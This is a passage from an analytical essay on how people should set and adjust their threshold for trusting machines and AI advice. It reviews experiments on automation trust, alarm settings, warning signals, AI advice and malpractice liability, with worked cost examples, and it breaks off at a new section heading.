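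Kalra puts the right standard for selling the cars somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, because a crash could provoke a backlash that halts the industry. Suppose a backlash would wipe out all the benefit of early introduction, while waiting carried no such risk. In the two scenarios, early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%. If a backlash only delayed the cars by some years, the threshold would be higher.

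Zehnle and colleagues found that AI in transport and public safety drew more negative responses than AI in business, even though aversion overall was fading. A regulator who expects people to punish a self-driving car's errors severely has a reason to set a higher standard for the car, whether or not the public's standard is sensible.

The model also treats the cars' safety as known, although Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there was no accepted method for establishing when a car had reached a given standard. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and in 2016 there was one death for roughly every 86 million miles. Being 95% confident that a car causes deaths no more often than that would require observing about 260 million miles without a death. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a car's injury rate could be established sooner, but it measures a less serious harm.

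RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

### When a stricter standard makes sense

A machine that makes as many errors as a person may still do more harm, because its errors can all happen at once. Two of the Swedish women raised this point. A radiologist having a bad day misses a few cancers, but a fault in an AI system could affect every patient it screens.

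Suppose human readers misdiagnose 10% of 10,000 patients a year, independently of one another. They will nearly always make between 940 and 1,060 errors. An AI system that gets 9% wrong in most years, but 29% wrong in one year out of 20 because of a faulty update, also averages 10%. In the bad year it misdiagnoses 2,900 patients. If the hospitals can find and re-examine only 1,500 of them, 1,400 go without the right treatment, whereas the human readers' mistakes never exceed what the hospitals can handle. It is reasonable here to hold the AI to a stricter standard for average error, but harder to justify where the harm simply adds up from one patient to the next. Shared faults also have an advantage, because a single repair can correct them everywhere, while a hospital has to retrain its readers one at a time.

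Responsibility can also raise the threshold. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a human colleague, but the same automatic controller always ran the pump. Trust influenced the decision more when operators thought they were handing control to a machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that people may feel they share responsibility with a human partner but bear all of it themselves when the partner is a machine.

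Someone in that position has more to lose from a machine's error. Suppose both kinds of error carry a loss of 10. If the operator expects blame to add 5 to the loss from accepting a wrong output, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The higher threshold is sensible for the operator but not for the dairy's customers, who gain nothing when the operator avoids blame. Clearer rules about who answers for the machine's errors would do more to align the operator's threshold with the customers' interests than a better machine would.

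Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people should tolerate AI that makes mistakes as often as humans do, but different ones. Unfamiliar mistakes can be more dangerous because colleagues don't know to look for them. Suppose human readers are wrong about 10% of patients and the doctors treating those patients notice 60% of the errors, so 4% of patients are harmed. If the same doctors notice only 30% of an AI system's errors, the system can be wrong about at most 5.7% of patients without doing more harm than the human readers. The ratio of 5.7 to 10 is close to the ratio between the two standards in the Copenhagen poll, although the poll doesn't show that the staff reasoned this way.

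When a person and a machine both examine every case, they can catch each other's errors if they go wrong on different cases. In Copenhagen, a specialist later read every X-ray that the AI system had sorted. An error could still misdirect a patient's care for a while, but the more the system's mistakes differed from the specialist's, the more of them the specialist was likely to find.

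## How does experience move a machine across the threshold?

Most people learn how competent a machine is by using it. A few uses are a small sample, so someone with a sensible threshold can still reject a good machine or accept a poor one by chance.

Suppose a dairy operator sets a pump correctly 92% of the time by hand. Allowing for the labour that automation saves, the operator should trust a controller that is right more than 90% of the time. The operator tries a new controller for ten settings and decides to trust it if it makes at most one mistake. A controller that is right 95% of the time has a 59.9% chance of making no mistakes and a 31.5% chance of making exactly one, so the operator will wrongly distrust it 8.6% of the time. The operator will wrongly trust a controller that is right only 80% of the time in 37.6% of such trials.

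If the operator required ten good settings out of ten, the poor controller would rarely pass, but the good one would fail two times in five.

| Test | Chance of distrusting the 95% controller | Chance of trusting the 80% controller |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure in 10 settings | 8.6% | 37.6% |
| No failures in 10 settings | 40.1% | 10.7% |
| At most five failures in 50 settings | 3.8% | 4.8% |

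In a trial of ten settings, a stricter test makes the dairy less likely to trust a poor controller but more likely to distrust a good one. A longer trial makes both errors less likely, but the dairy has to use a poor controller for longer before finding out that it is poor.

Which of the short tests is better depends partly on how common good controllers are. At the earlier costs of €500 for a bad setting and €10 for setting the pump by hand, using the 80% controller costs the dairy €50 a setting more than manual control, and rejecting the 95% controller costs it €25 a setting. If the two controllers are equally common, mistakes cost an average of about €7.70 a setting under the strict test and €10.50 under the lenient one. The lenient test costs less once good controllers make up more than about 63% of those on the market. An operator who has good reason to think most controllers are competent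 should therefore be more willing to forgive a single bad setting.

### Errors that do no harm

People lose trust in a machine even over errors that do no harm. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave the pump on automatic or control it by hand. The pump might deliver the correct flow, be off by a constant amount, or vary at random, and the display of its flow rate might be accurate or wrong in the same ways. Operators' trust fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's performance.

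Losing trust in a machine after a harmless error can be reasonable if that error may share a cause with a harmful one. For example, a loose wire that makes a pump's display jump could later affect the pump itself.

The experiment was small, with only six engineering students according to Jieun Lee, and later attempts to repeat it had mixed results. FORRT's atlas entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists one replication, which Lee and colleagues published in 2021, and records its outcome as "failed". Lee's thesis of the previous year describes a replication with 12 students. Three let the main vat run dry, which shut down the plant, so Lee analysed the other nine. Most of the original results did not recur:

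| | Muir and Moray | Lee's replication |
|---|---|---|
| **Best predictor of trust** | Competence | Responsibility |
| **Best predictor as operators gained experience** | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout |
| **Errors in the pump's control** | Lowered trust | No reliable effect on trust |
| **Errors in the pump's display** | Lowered trust | Random errors lowered trust |
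| **Time on automatic control** | 12% | 64% |

The change from competence to responsibility matters less than it might seem, because Lee measured both with questions about performance. For competence, Lee asked how well the pump did its job and produced the requested flow. For responsibility, the question was how well it did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk in the system. Operators' answers to the two questions were strongly correlated (0.79). The dependability question asked how far operators could count on the pump, which is nearly the same as asking whether they trusted it. These results still support the idea that trust follows perceived competence, but they give little support to any particular sequence of stages.

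Operators lost more milk when the pump was steadily 10% too fast (an average score of 90.8%) than when it varied slightly at random (95.1%), but the steady error did not reliably lower their trust. A randomly varying display lowered trust from 83.0 to 74.9 out of 100 without reliably changing their scores. Lee found the same effect of the display in a further experiment with ten engineering students. Operators may notice a fluctuating number more easily than a pump that is always slightly too fast. If so, the errors that lower trust most are the ones people can see, which are not necessarily the ones that harm performance.

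With nine operators, the replication could easily have missed a moderate effect of pump errors, and some operators could not tell what kind of error had occurred. The conditions also differed from the original, because Muir and Moray's students earned a bonus and Lee's did not, and Lee did not know all the original plant's settings. Lee suggests that the operators may have used the automatic pump more because people had become more used to automation since the 1980s. But three of the nine used only automatic control and three only manual, so a few people with different habits would have changed the average considerably.

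### Does trust turn at 70%?

*Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019) tested a wider range of competence. Thirty people played quality inspectors in a glass factory. On each trial, a monitor lit a warning lamp if it classified a glass as faulty, and the participant chose whether to pass the glass or examine it, without having seen it. The screen then showed the glass's true condition and added an imaginary $100 for a correct choice or deducted $100 for a wrong one. Participants rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7 after every trial. They used seven monitors, with accuracies from 30% to 90%, for 30 trials each.

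After five trials, participants' average trust in the monitors matched the order of their accuracy, and after about 25 trials it stopped changing. Trust rose in monitors that were more than about 70% accurate and fell in less accurate ones. Yu and colleagues call 70% the threshold between growing and declining trust, and recommend that designers take it into account.

That figure is higher than the costs justify. The reward and the fine were equal, so the right threshold for following a monitor was 50%. Participants would have done best with the 60% monitor by always following it, but their trust in it declined. The 30% monitor was useful too, because always doing the opposite of its advice would have been right 70% of the time.

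Participants followed the monitors more often than their trust ratings suggested. When they thought a monitor was 60% accurate, they followed it about 80% of the time on average. If it really was 60% accurate and they chose at random when to ignore it, they would have been right on 56% of glasses, compared with 60% if they had always followed it. Even participants who gave a monitor the lowest trust rating followed it on nearly half of the last five trials. Some may have been experimenting or guessing, since they had no glass to look at and no real money at stake.

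A simpler explanation for the turning point is that trust rises when a machine does better than someone expected and falls when it does worse. If participants began by expecting monitors to be right about 70% of the time, the turning point would be 70%, whatever accuracy they required before relying on one. They had practised on a monitor that was always right, which may have raised their expectations. If they had practised on a poor one, the turning point might have been 55%. This 70% figure is different from the similar figure for the accuracy at which automated aids begin to improve people's performance.

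Users outside the laboratory seldom learn the truth after every decision, and they usually have some evidence of their own. They may also get advice in conversation instead of from a lamp. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that a long conversation could give people more information about an assistant's competence, or mislead them through rhetoric and appeals to authority. According to the paper, it is still unknown how people adjust their trust over repeated natural conversations.

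### Why one failure outweighs one success

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how much each success and failure of an automated aid changed people's trust in it. The 75 participants first looked at 150 pictures. On each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered, received the aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

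| The participant's first choice | The aid's advice | The final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Each failure lowered trust in the aid by between 3.7 and 5.0 points, and each success raised it by between 1.2 and 1.9. Roughly three successes were therefore needed to make up for one failure.

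Researchers often describe the greater effect of failures on trust as a negativity bias, but someone who weighed all the evidence equally would show a similar pattern. Suppose a user has seen a machine get 15 outputs out of 20 right and estimates its competence at 75%. One more success would raise the estimate by 1.2 points, to 76.2% (16 out of 21), while one more failure would lower it by 3.6 points, to 71.4% (15 out of 21). The failure changes the estimate three times as much because it is further from what the user expected. People who expect near perfection from a machine should lose even more trust when it fails.

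This explanation does not fit all the results. If unbiased users expect the aid to be right 90% of the time, they should react about nine times as strongly to a failure as to a success, but only a little over twice as strongly if they expect 70%. Yang and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how much trust changed after each trial. However, participants did not know their aid's accuracy at the start, so the groups' expectations may not have differed much until late in the experiment.

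A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). Yang and colleagues treat this as a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. The difference may also be reasonable, because correct advice is more useful to someone who would otherwise have been wrong, and a user deciding whether to rely on an aid needs to know how often it will help.

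The reverse effect was weaker. Wrong advice lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points when the participant had first chosen correctly and by 4.2 when the participant had also been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the difference is real, it could reflect the difficulty of the question, since an aid that fails where a person succeeded may have missed an easy one.

The effect of the final outcome on trust is harder to justify. When the aid gave wrong advice to participants who had first chosen correctly, trust in it fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and 3.7 if they kept their own answer. The aid made the same kind of error in both cases, and the participant's decision determined whether the final answer was wrong. Correct advice did not raise trust reliably more when participants followed it than when they ignored it.

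A supervisor who catches a machine's errors may think better of the machine than its record warrants. If a dairy operator always notices a bad pump setting before any milk spoils, the operator may come to treat the controller's failures as minor. A less attentive operator on the next shift will get a much worse result from the same controller.

### Why misplaced distrust lasts

An operator who stops using a machine also stops collecting evidence about it. Suppose operators review a controller after every ten settings, keep it if at most one of the ten was bad, and otherwise return to manual control for good. After three reviews, only about 5% of operators will still be using the 80% controller. The 95% controller passes each review 91.4% of the time, but after ten reviews 59% of operators will have rejected it. By then, most operators who wrongly trusted the 80% controller have stopped using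 it, but the number who wrongly reject the 95% controller keeps growing because they never try it again.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether one-sided feedback of this kind makes people distrust each other in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game for money. Some participants learned how a stranger had behaved only if they had trusted that stranger, as usually happens in life, while others learned it whatever they had decided.

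*The Trust Gap*, an article on the website PsyBlog, describes an experiment in which 120 participants could keep €7.50 or hand it to a stranger. If they handed it over, the pot grew to €30 and the stranger decided whether to share it equally. Trusting would therefore turn €7.50 into €15 or nothing, so it made sense if the chance of sharing was above 50%. Participants thought that 52% of the strangers would share, but in fact 80% would. Those who received feedback on every stranger raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money about 70% of the time. Those who received one-sided feedback or none remained more cynical. Paying people for accurate estimates did not remove the error.

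People may also underestimate how trustworthy others are in order to avoid costly mistakes, a theory that Fetchenhauer and colleagues mention in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*. But caution doesn't require a low estimate, because someone who correctly thinks that 80% of people are trustworthy can still insist on 90% before trusting anyone.

Feedback about machines is often just as one-sided as feedback about strangers in a game, although a pump, unlike a stranger, does not choose whether to be honest.

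Unwarranted trust can last just as long as unwarranted distrust if the machine's errors are hard to see, as they were on the *Royal Majesty*. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, so trust can also reduce the evidence they see. If the dairy's operators notice only half of the 80% controller's bad settings, it will seem like a 90% controller to them. About 40% of them will then still be using it after three reviews, instead of 5%. One-sided feedback favours distrust only when users can easily see the machine's failures.

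### Relying on a machine in order to learn about it

People who rely only on machines they already have reason to trust will miss some good ones. Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, argue that people should sometimes trust beyond the evidence. In their view, a partner needs some initial trust to be able to prove trustworthy, and may deserve another chance after a failure. They point to games in which two players keep betraying each other. Each has good reason to expect another betrayal, and the pattern ends only if one of them risks cooperating.

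Their experiment used a different game. In each of 120 rounds, participants received 40 points to keep or divide among three partners. Some participants thought the partners were people and others thought they were computer programs, but all three were programs. A partner that accepted points received four times as many and returned three-quarters of that, so participants tripled whatever they sent. One partner was available in every round, another in about one round in three, and the last in about one in six. After round 70, the partners returned only as much as participants had sent, so sending points no longer brought a profit.

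Participants quickly sent less to the partner they had trusted most and, for a short time, slightly more to the two they had trusted least. Collins and Juvina interpret the increase as an attempt to build new relationships when an old one had stopped paying. Whether participants thought they were dealing with people or programs made little difference.

The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The increase was small and brief, and the main statistical analysis did not detect it. Collins and Juvina recruited 44 people and excluded 11 whose choices looked erratic. Participants who took points away from their favourite partner may also have moved some of those points elsewhere without any plan to rebuild trust. The experiment could not show that the strategy works, because the partners never became more generous in return.

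Relying on a machine such as a pump controller won't make it more competent, but it will provide information about how competent it is. Suppose an operator requires a controller to be right 90% of the time, and thinks there is a 30% chance that a new one is right 95% of the time and a 70% chance that it is right only 80% of the time. The operator's overall estimate is then 84.5%, so on the present evidence the operator should reject it.

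A trial may still be worthwhile. Over a trial of 50 settings, the dairy should expect to lose €27.50 per setting, or €1,375 in all. The operator then keeps the controller if it has made no more than five bad settings. Over the next 1,000 settings, this policy gains the dairy about €5,500 on average, allowing for the times when the poor controller passes. The trial leaves the dairy about €4,200 better off than rejecting the controller at once. With only 100 settings to come, the average gain would be about €550, which is less than the trial's expected loss.

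An operator who does this is relying on a controller without trusting it. Collins and Juvina measure trust by the number of points sent, so they would probably count the trial as excessive trust. But if trust is an attitude, the operator's can be perfectly calibrated throughout. If the controller displays its choice, the operator could learn at even lower risk by setting the pump by hand and noting what the controller would have done.

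### What users of a coding agent approve

Users can choose how much to rely on an AI agent that writes and runs code. They can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let it work alone and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%.

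Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for newer users. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt. Those who have stopped approving every action must step in while the agent is working. Experienced users therefore seem to supervise the agent in a different way, unlike the operators in Muir and Moray's plant, who monitored the automation less as they came to trust it.

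The change in approvals could be a reasonable response to a good record. If a bad action would be 50 times as burdensome as a check, checking each action is worthwhile only while the agent is right less than 98% of the time. A user whose estimate of the agent's accuracy rises from 95% to 99% should stop checking each one. Users may also stop because they are tired of clicking, or because they have learned which tasks they can safely hand over.

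Usage data cannot separate these reasons, and it leaves out the people who gave up. Someone who stopped using the agent after a bad first week does not appear among the experienced users, even if the agent has since improved. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore reflect who stayed rather than growing trust.

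## Do people move the threshold when the consequences change?

If the consequences of accepting a wrong output get worse and those of rejecting a right one stay the same, people should demand more of a machine before they trust it. Researchers can test whether they do by telling participants the size of the penalty for each error and then changing it.

### Setting an alarm when the costs are known

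In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010), 72 engineering students could adjust an alarm that inspected raw material. The alarm showed red if a product seemed likely to be faulty and green otherwise, and the students then decided whether to make the product. They knew whether 15% or 85% of a batch was faulty, and how many points they would lose for each type of error. In some batches, they lost 120 points for a miss (making a faulty product) and 50 for a false alarm (discarding a good one). In others, these penalties were reversed.

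The students chose the machine's cut-off rather than their own threshold for trust, but the same rule applies. When misses cost 120 and false alarms cost 50, they should discard any product with more than a 29% (50/170) chance of being faulty. When the costs are reversed, the threshold is 71%.

The alarm's setting was a ratio: how many times more likely a reading had to be from a faulty product than from a good one before the alarm turned red. Signal detection theory gives the best ratio as

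(share of good products ÷ share of faulty ones) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

With 15% of products faulty, the best setting is (85/15) × (50/120), or 2.4, when misses cost more than false alarms, and (85/15) × (120/50), or 13.6, when false alarms cost more. Reversing the costs should therefore have led the students to multiply their setting by 5.8, but on average they multiplied it by only about 1.6.

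The students responded better to the share of faulty products, though still too little. When the share fell from 85% to 15%, they should have multiplied the setting by 32, but on average they multiplied it by about 7. Psychologists call moving in the right direction but not far enough "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the ratio.

As extra help while trying out settings, a third of the students saw *predictive values*, the chance that a product is faulty when the alarm is red and the chance that it is good when the alarm is green. Another third saw *diagnostic values*, the shares of faulty and good products that the alarm would classify correctly. Students with predictive values responded almost perfectly to the share of faulty products, multiplying the setting by about 37, but they barely responded to the costs.

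A second experiment, with 57 students, compared the two responses. Botzer and colleagues changed either the share of faulty products or the costs from the same starting point, choosing figures so that both changes required the same new setting.

| Change | Setting should be divided by | Students with predictive values divided it by | Students with diagnostic values divided it by |
|---|---|---|---|
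| Faulty products rise from 30% to 85% | 13 | 18 | 2.3 |
| Misses go from costing less than false alarms to costing more | 13 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The students' explanations suggest why predictive values didn't help with costs. Many said they had looked for a setting that made them about 95% sure of one kind of result and about 85% sure of the other, which doesn't take into account what errors cost. When 15% of products were faulty and misses were the costlier error, only about 72% of the red signals would have been correct at the best setting. Students with predictive values chose settings at which 82% were correct, and so let more faulty products through. Botzer and colleagues think people find it hard to accept that a good setting can produce such unreliable signals.

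Ignoring the costs of errors did limited damage in this task. The detection rates that Botzer and colleagues report imply an average loss of about 5.0 points per product with perfect settings, and about 5.6 with settings that allowed perfectly for the share of faulty products but ignored the costs. The difference is small because one error cost only 2.4 times as much as the other, and it would be much greater for a fire alarm or a cancer test. In the first experiment, students with predictive values actually lost 8.7 points per product, and those with no extra information lost 11.8. Much of the loss probably came from erratic settings and from students disregarding 5% to 10% of signals, when following every signal would have been best.

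An earlier experiment by Lehto and colleagues was more encouraging. According to Botzer and colleagues, people who adjusted their own alarm did nearly as well as people whose alarm adjusted automatically to the optimum, despite moving the setting in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Botzer and colleagues still recommend setting alarms automatically where possible.

### Paying for a warning

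The students may have struggled partly because the task was unfamiliar, since few people adjust an alarm by choosing a ratio. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 people a simpler task by asking how much they would pay for a warning.

In an experiment by Ugarov and colleagues, participants started with $25 and lost $20 if a black ball came up, unless they had spent $5 on protection. Before deciding whether to buy protection, they could bid up to $5 for a warning about the ball's colour. They knew the chance of a black ball and how often the warning would give false alarms and misses. The researchers kept the $20 loss and the $5 price of protection fixed but varied how common black balls were, which changed how often each error occurred and therefore how much it cost on average.

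When black balls are rare, there are many chances for a false alarm and few for a miss. For someone who cares only about the average result, the warnings would be worth the following amounts:

| Chance of a black ball | Perfect warning | False alarms on 20% of safe balls, no misses | Misses 20% of black balls, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

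At a 10% chance of a black ball, an increase in the false-alarm rate should reduce a bid three times as much as an equal increase in the miss rate, and at 50% this ratio should be reversed. Participants instead reduced their bids by about the same amount for either error, whatever the chance of a black ball. For warnings whose only errors were false alarms, they overpaid by an average of 61 cents when black balls were rare and underpaid by 44 cents when they were common.

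Ugarov and colleagues tested several explanations, including participants' attitudes to risk and their skill at updating probabilities, but none fully accounted for the results. They concluded that many participants didn't distinguish the two errors. The experiment presented each warning as a hint from a gremlin picked at random from a group. The group could include some gremlins who always said "black" and some who always said "white". When participants explained their decisions, 70 of 206 mentioned how many dishonest gremlins there were, or whether there were any.

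Another result supports this explanation. If the only dishonest gremlins are those that always say "black", a hint of "white" must be true. Yet 28% of participants still paid for protection after such a hint, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were honest. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, false alarms also seemed to make people rely less on the alarm's silence, perhaps because the false alarms were noisy and interrupted them. The gremlins interrupted nobody, so people can evidently make this mistake without being interrupted.

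Participants did better when they had only one probability to consider. Without a warning, protection was worth buying if the chance of a black ball was above 25%. 13% of participants bought it when the chance was 10%, and 70% did when it was 30%. Most people could therefore weigh a stated risk against a stated cost, at least roughly.

### Answering every alarm

People seemed to take no notice of which kinds of errors an alarm made in an experiment reported in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014). Sixty students operated a simulated mine, where they earned three minerals a second while they kept the mouse on a moving drill. A cart on a second, hidden screen occasionally filled up. Sending it off when it was full earned 100 minerals, but sending it off too early lost 50. A tone was meant to signal that the cart was full, but students had to switch screens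 to check.

The four versions of the alarm were equally good at telling full carts from empty ones. The most sensitive caught 91% of full carts and gave false alarms for 15% of empty ones. The least sensitive caught 67% and gave false alarms for 3%. Students who cared about false alarms should have ignored more of the most sensitive alarm's tones, and those who cared about misses should have checked the cart more often when the least sensitive alarm was silent.

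Students answered about 97% of tones on average, with no reliable difference between the versions, and they checked the cart unprompted about equally often in each. The more often an alarm sounded, the more often they switched screens in response. Zuniga and colleagues conclude that students responded to the alarm rate rather than the kind of error. They attribute this to a simple reward structure and the lack of any explicit penalty for trusting the alarm. A computer model that learned only from the reward for finding a full cart behaved in much the same way.

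On this explanation, the students' behaviour seems sensible. If a glance at the cart took two seconds, a false alarm lost them six minerals, while ignoring a true alarm lost them 94 (the 100 for the cart minus the six they saved by not looking). They should therefore have answered any alarm that was right more than 6% of the time, and all four alarms were right more than half the time. The cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding after many false alarms, may have been absent because false alarms did so little harm.

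The students' response to misses is harder to judge. They got no feedback when the alarm missed a full cart, so they may not have realised how often this happened. Each group also had only about 15 students, and their checking habits varied widely, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

### When more is at stake

The threshold should depend on the size of the loss from one error relative to the loss from the other. If the stakes rise and both losses double, the threshold should stay where it is, although people have more reason to think carefully.

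*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) studied people who received conflicting advice from a human and a machine. In the experiment, 126 students had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map recommended one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Afterwards, the students rated how risky the situation had been and how much they trusted each adviser.

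Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map was no different. Those who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. An earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes had found that people relied more on automation when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues criticise that experiment for having only 40 participants and possibly inconsistent advice from the human, but their own study has a larger weakness because they only asked students about risk afterwards, whereas Lyons and Stokes varied it. Students who found the officer convincing may have rated the city as more dangerous for that reason. The two results may not conflict, because Pearson and colleagues compared ratings of trust while Lyons and Stokes measured reliance.

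*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) varied the stakes of following an AI system's advice. Participants examined 40 imitation X-rays of cartoon creatures for an invented bone disease, first alone and then with advice that was right in 28 of the 40 cases. The low-stakes group heard that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50 if at least 75% of their diagnoses were right. The high-stakes group heard that the disease was life-threatening and expected £4.50 if they got 90% right.

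Johnson predicted that higher stakes would make people more critical of the AI's errors. The 28 people in the high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses than the 24 in the low-stakes group, but they accepted more of the wrong advice and were no more accurate. When their first diagnosis was right and the AI's advice was wrong, the typical high-stakes participant kept their diagnosis 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group. That last difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054).

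The bonus gave participants no reason to change their threshold, because it depended on total accuracy and both kinds of wrong diagnosis counted the same. Ratings of trust in the AI also did not differ between the two groups. Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their own judgment deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share responsibility for the result. The experiment may also have changed the stakes less than intended, since the typical participant in both groups gave the task the highest possible rating for importance.

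Stakes had a different effect in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, or said that they didn't know. Some could ask an AI system for advice, but the researchers had picked questions it nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". They could expect to gain money by answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right.

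In the third study, a reminder of the stakes appeared before every question:

| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| **"I don't know", without AI** | 32% | 41% |
| **"I don't know", with AI available** | 2% | 8% |
| **Right answers, with AI available** | 11% | 16% |
| **Requests for AI advice, out of six** | 5.3 | 4.5 |

People were somewhat more cautious about the AI when money was at stake, but not nearly cautious enough. So few answers were right that they would have earned more by saying "I don't know" every time. The results were similar in another experiment that displayed the AI's advice automatically.

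The AI system's errors were deliberately extreme, so these figures do not show how often people go wrong with ordinary AI advice. They do show that a penalty for errors can make people ask for less advice, whereas Johnson's larger bonus was followed by more over-reliance. Several differences between the tasks could explain the different results. Johnson's participants saw the advice whether they wanted it or not, had to give a diagnosis, and used a system that was right 70% of the time.

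### Whose consequences count?

In these experiments, the person who made the decision also gained or lost by it. At work, other people often bear the losses, and the operator may care more about blame, time or sleep. Ugarov and colleagues mention the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The rig's general safety alarm had been switched off so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m., which may have added to the death toll. With the alarm off, the crew slept better and would be worse off only in a disaster.

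A doctor who uses AI may face a malpractice suit for following it or for overruling it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge such a doctor as if they were jurors. In the scenario, an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

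| | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended the standard dose** | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| **AI recommended the unusual dose** | 5.09 | 4.55 |

The potential jurors were most lenient towards a doctor who gave the standard dose on the AI's advice. They judged a doctor who gave the unusual dose because the AI recommended it slightly less harshly than one who overruled the AI to give the standard dose. Tobia and colleagues point out that the first of these two doctors had accepted advice that was wrong for the patient, while the second had rejected advice that was right. The jurors therefore treated under-reliance slightly more harshly than over-reliance.

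Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians, who were included because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases. All three groups again rated a doctor who accepted standard advice above one who rejected it, but the gap among Americans narrowed from 1.90 points in the first experiment to 0.71. When the advice was unusual, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it received about the same ratings. The incentive to follow AI therefore seems real but smaller than in the first experiment, and limited to advice that agrees with normal practice.

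Legal liability gives radiologists a stronger incentive to accept an AI system's warnings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the abnormality was a bleed in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, and 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found it, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

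Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Telling participants how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong changed their verdicts. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third.

Fear of a lawsuit could lower a radiologist's threshold for following up an alarm. Suppose that following up a false alarm does the patient 1 unit of harm, and dismissing a true one does 19. For the patient's sake, the radiologist should follow up any alarm with more than a 5% chance of being right. If the radiologist also expects to lose 20 units in court after dismissing a true alarm, the threshold falls to 2.5%. The radiologist will then follow up alarms with a 2.5% to 5% chance of being right, which on average does patients more harm than good. Bernstein's experiment cannot show how large this effect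 is, because nobody in it judged a radiologist who had followed up a false alarm.

The way a radiologist works can also change the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by the same team, gave 282 people the same hypothetical case of a missed brain bleed that AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, but 53% did when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient was no better off with two readings, since both missed the bleed. A second reading may catch errors in practice, but going by these verdicts, it would make radiologists less likely to be found at fault even if it did not.

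Other personal consequences, such as time lost to false alarms, give radiologists a reason to ignore the machine. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, found that 34% agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. Only two of the 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists may follow it more often than that suggests, because one who doesn't believe a warning can still accept it to avoid a lawsuit.

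### Costs, odds or the way people combine them?

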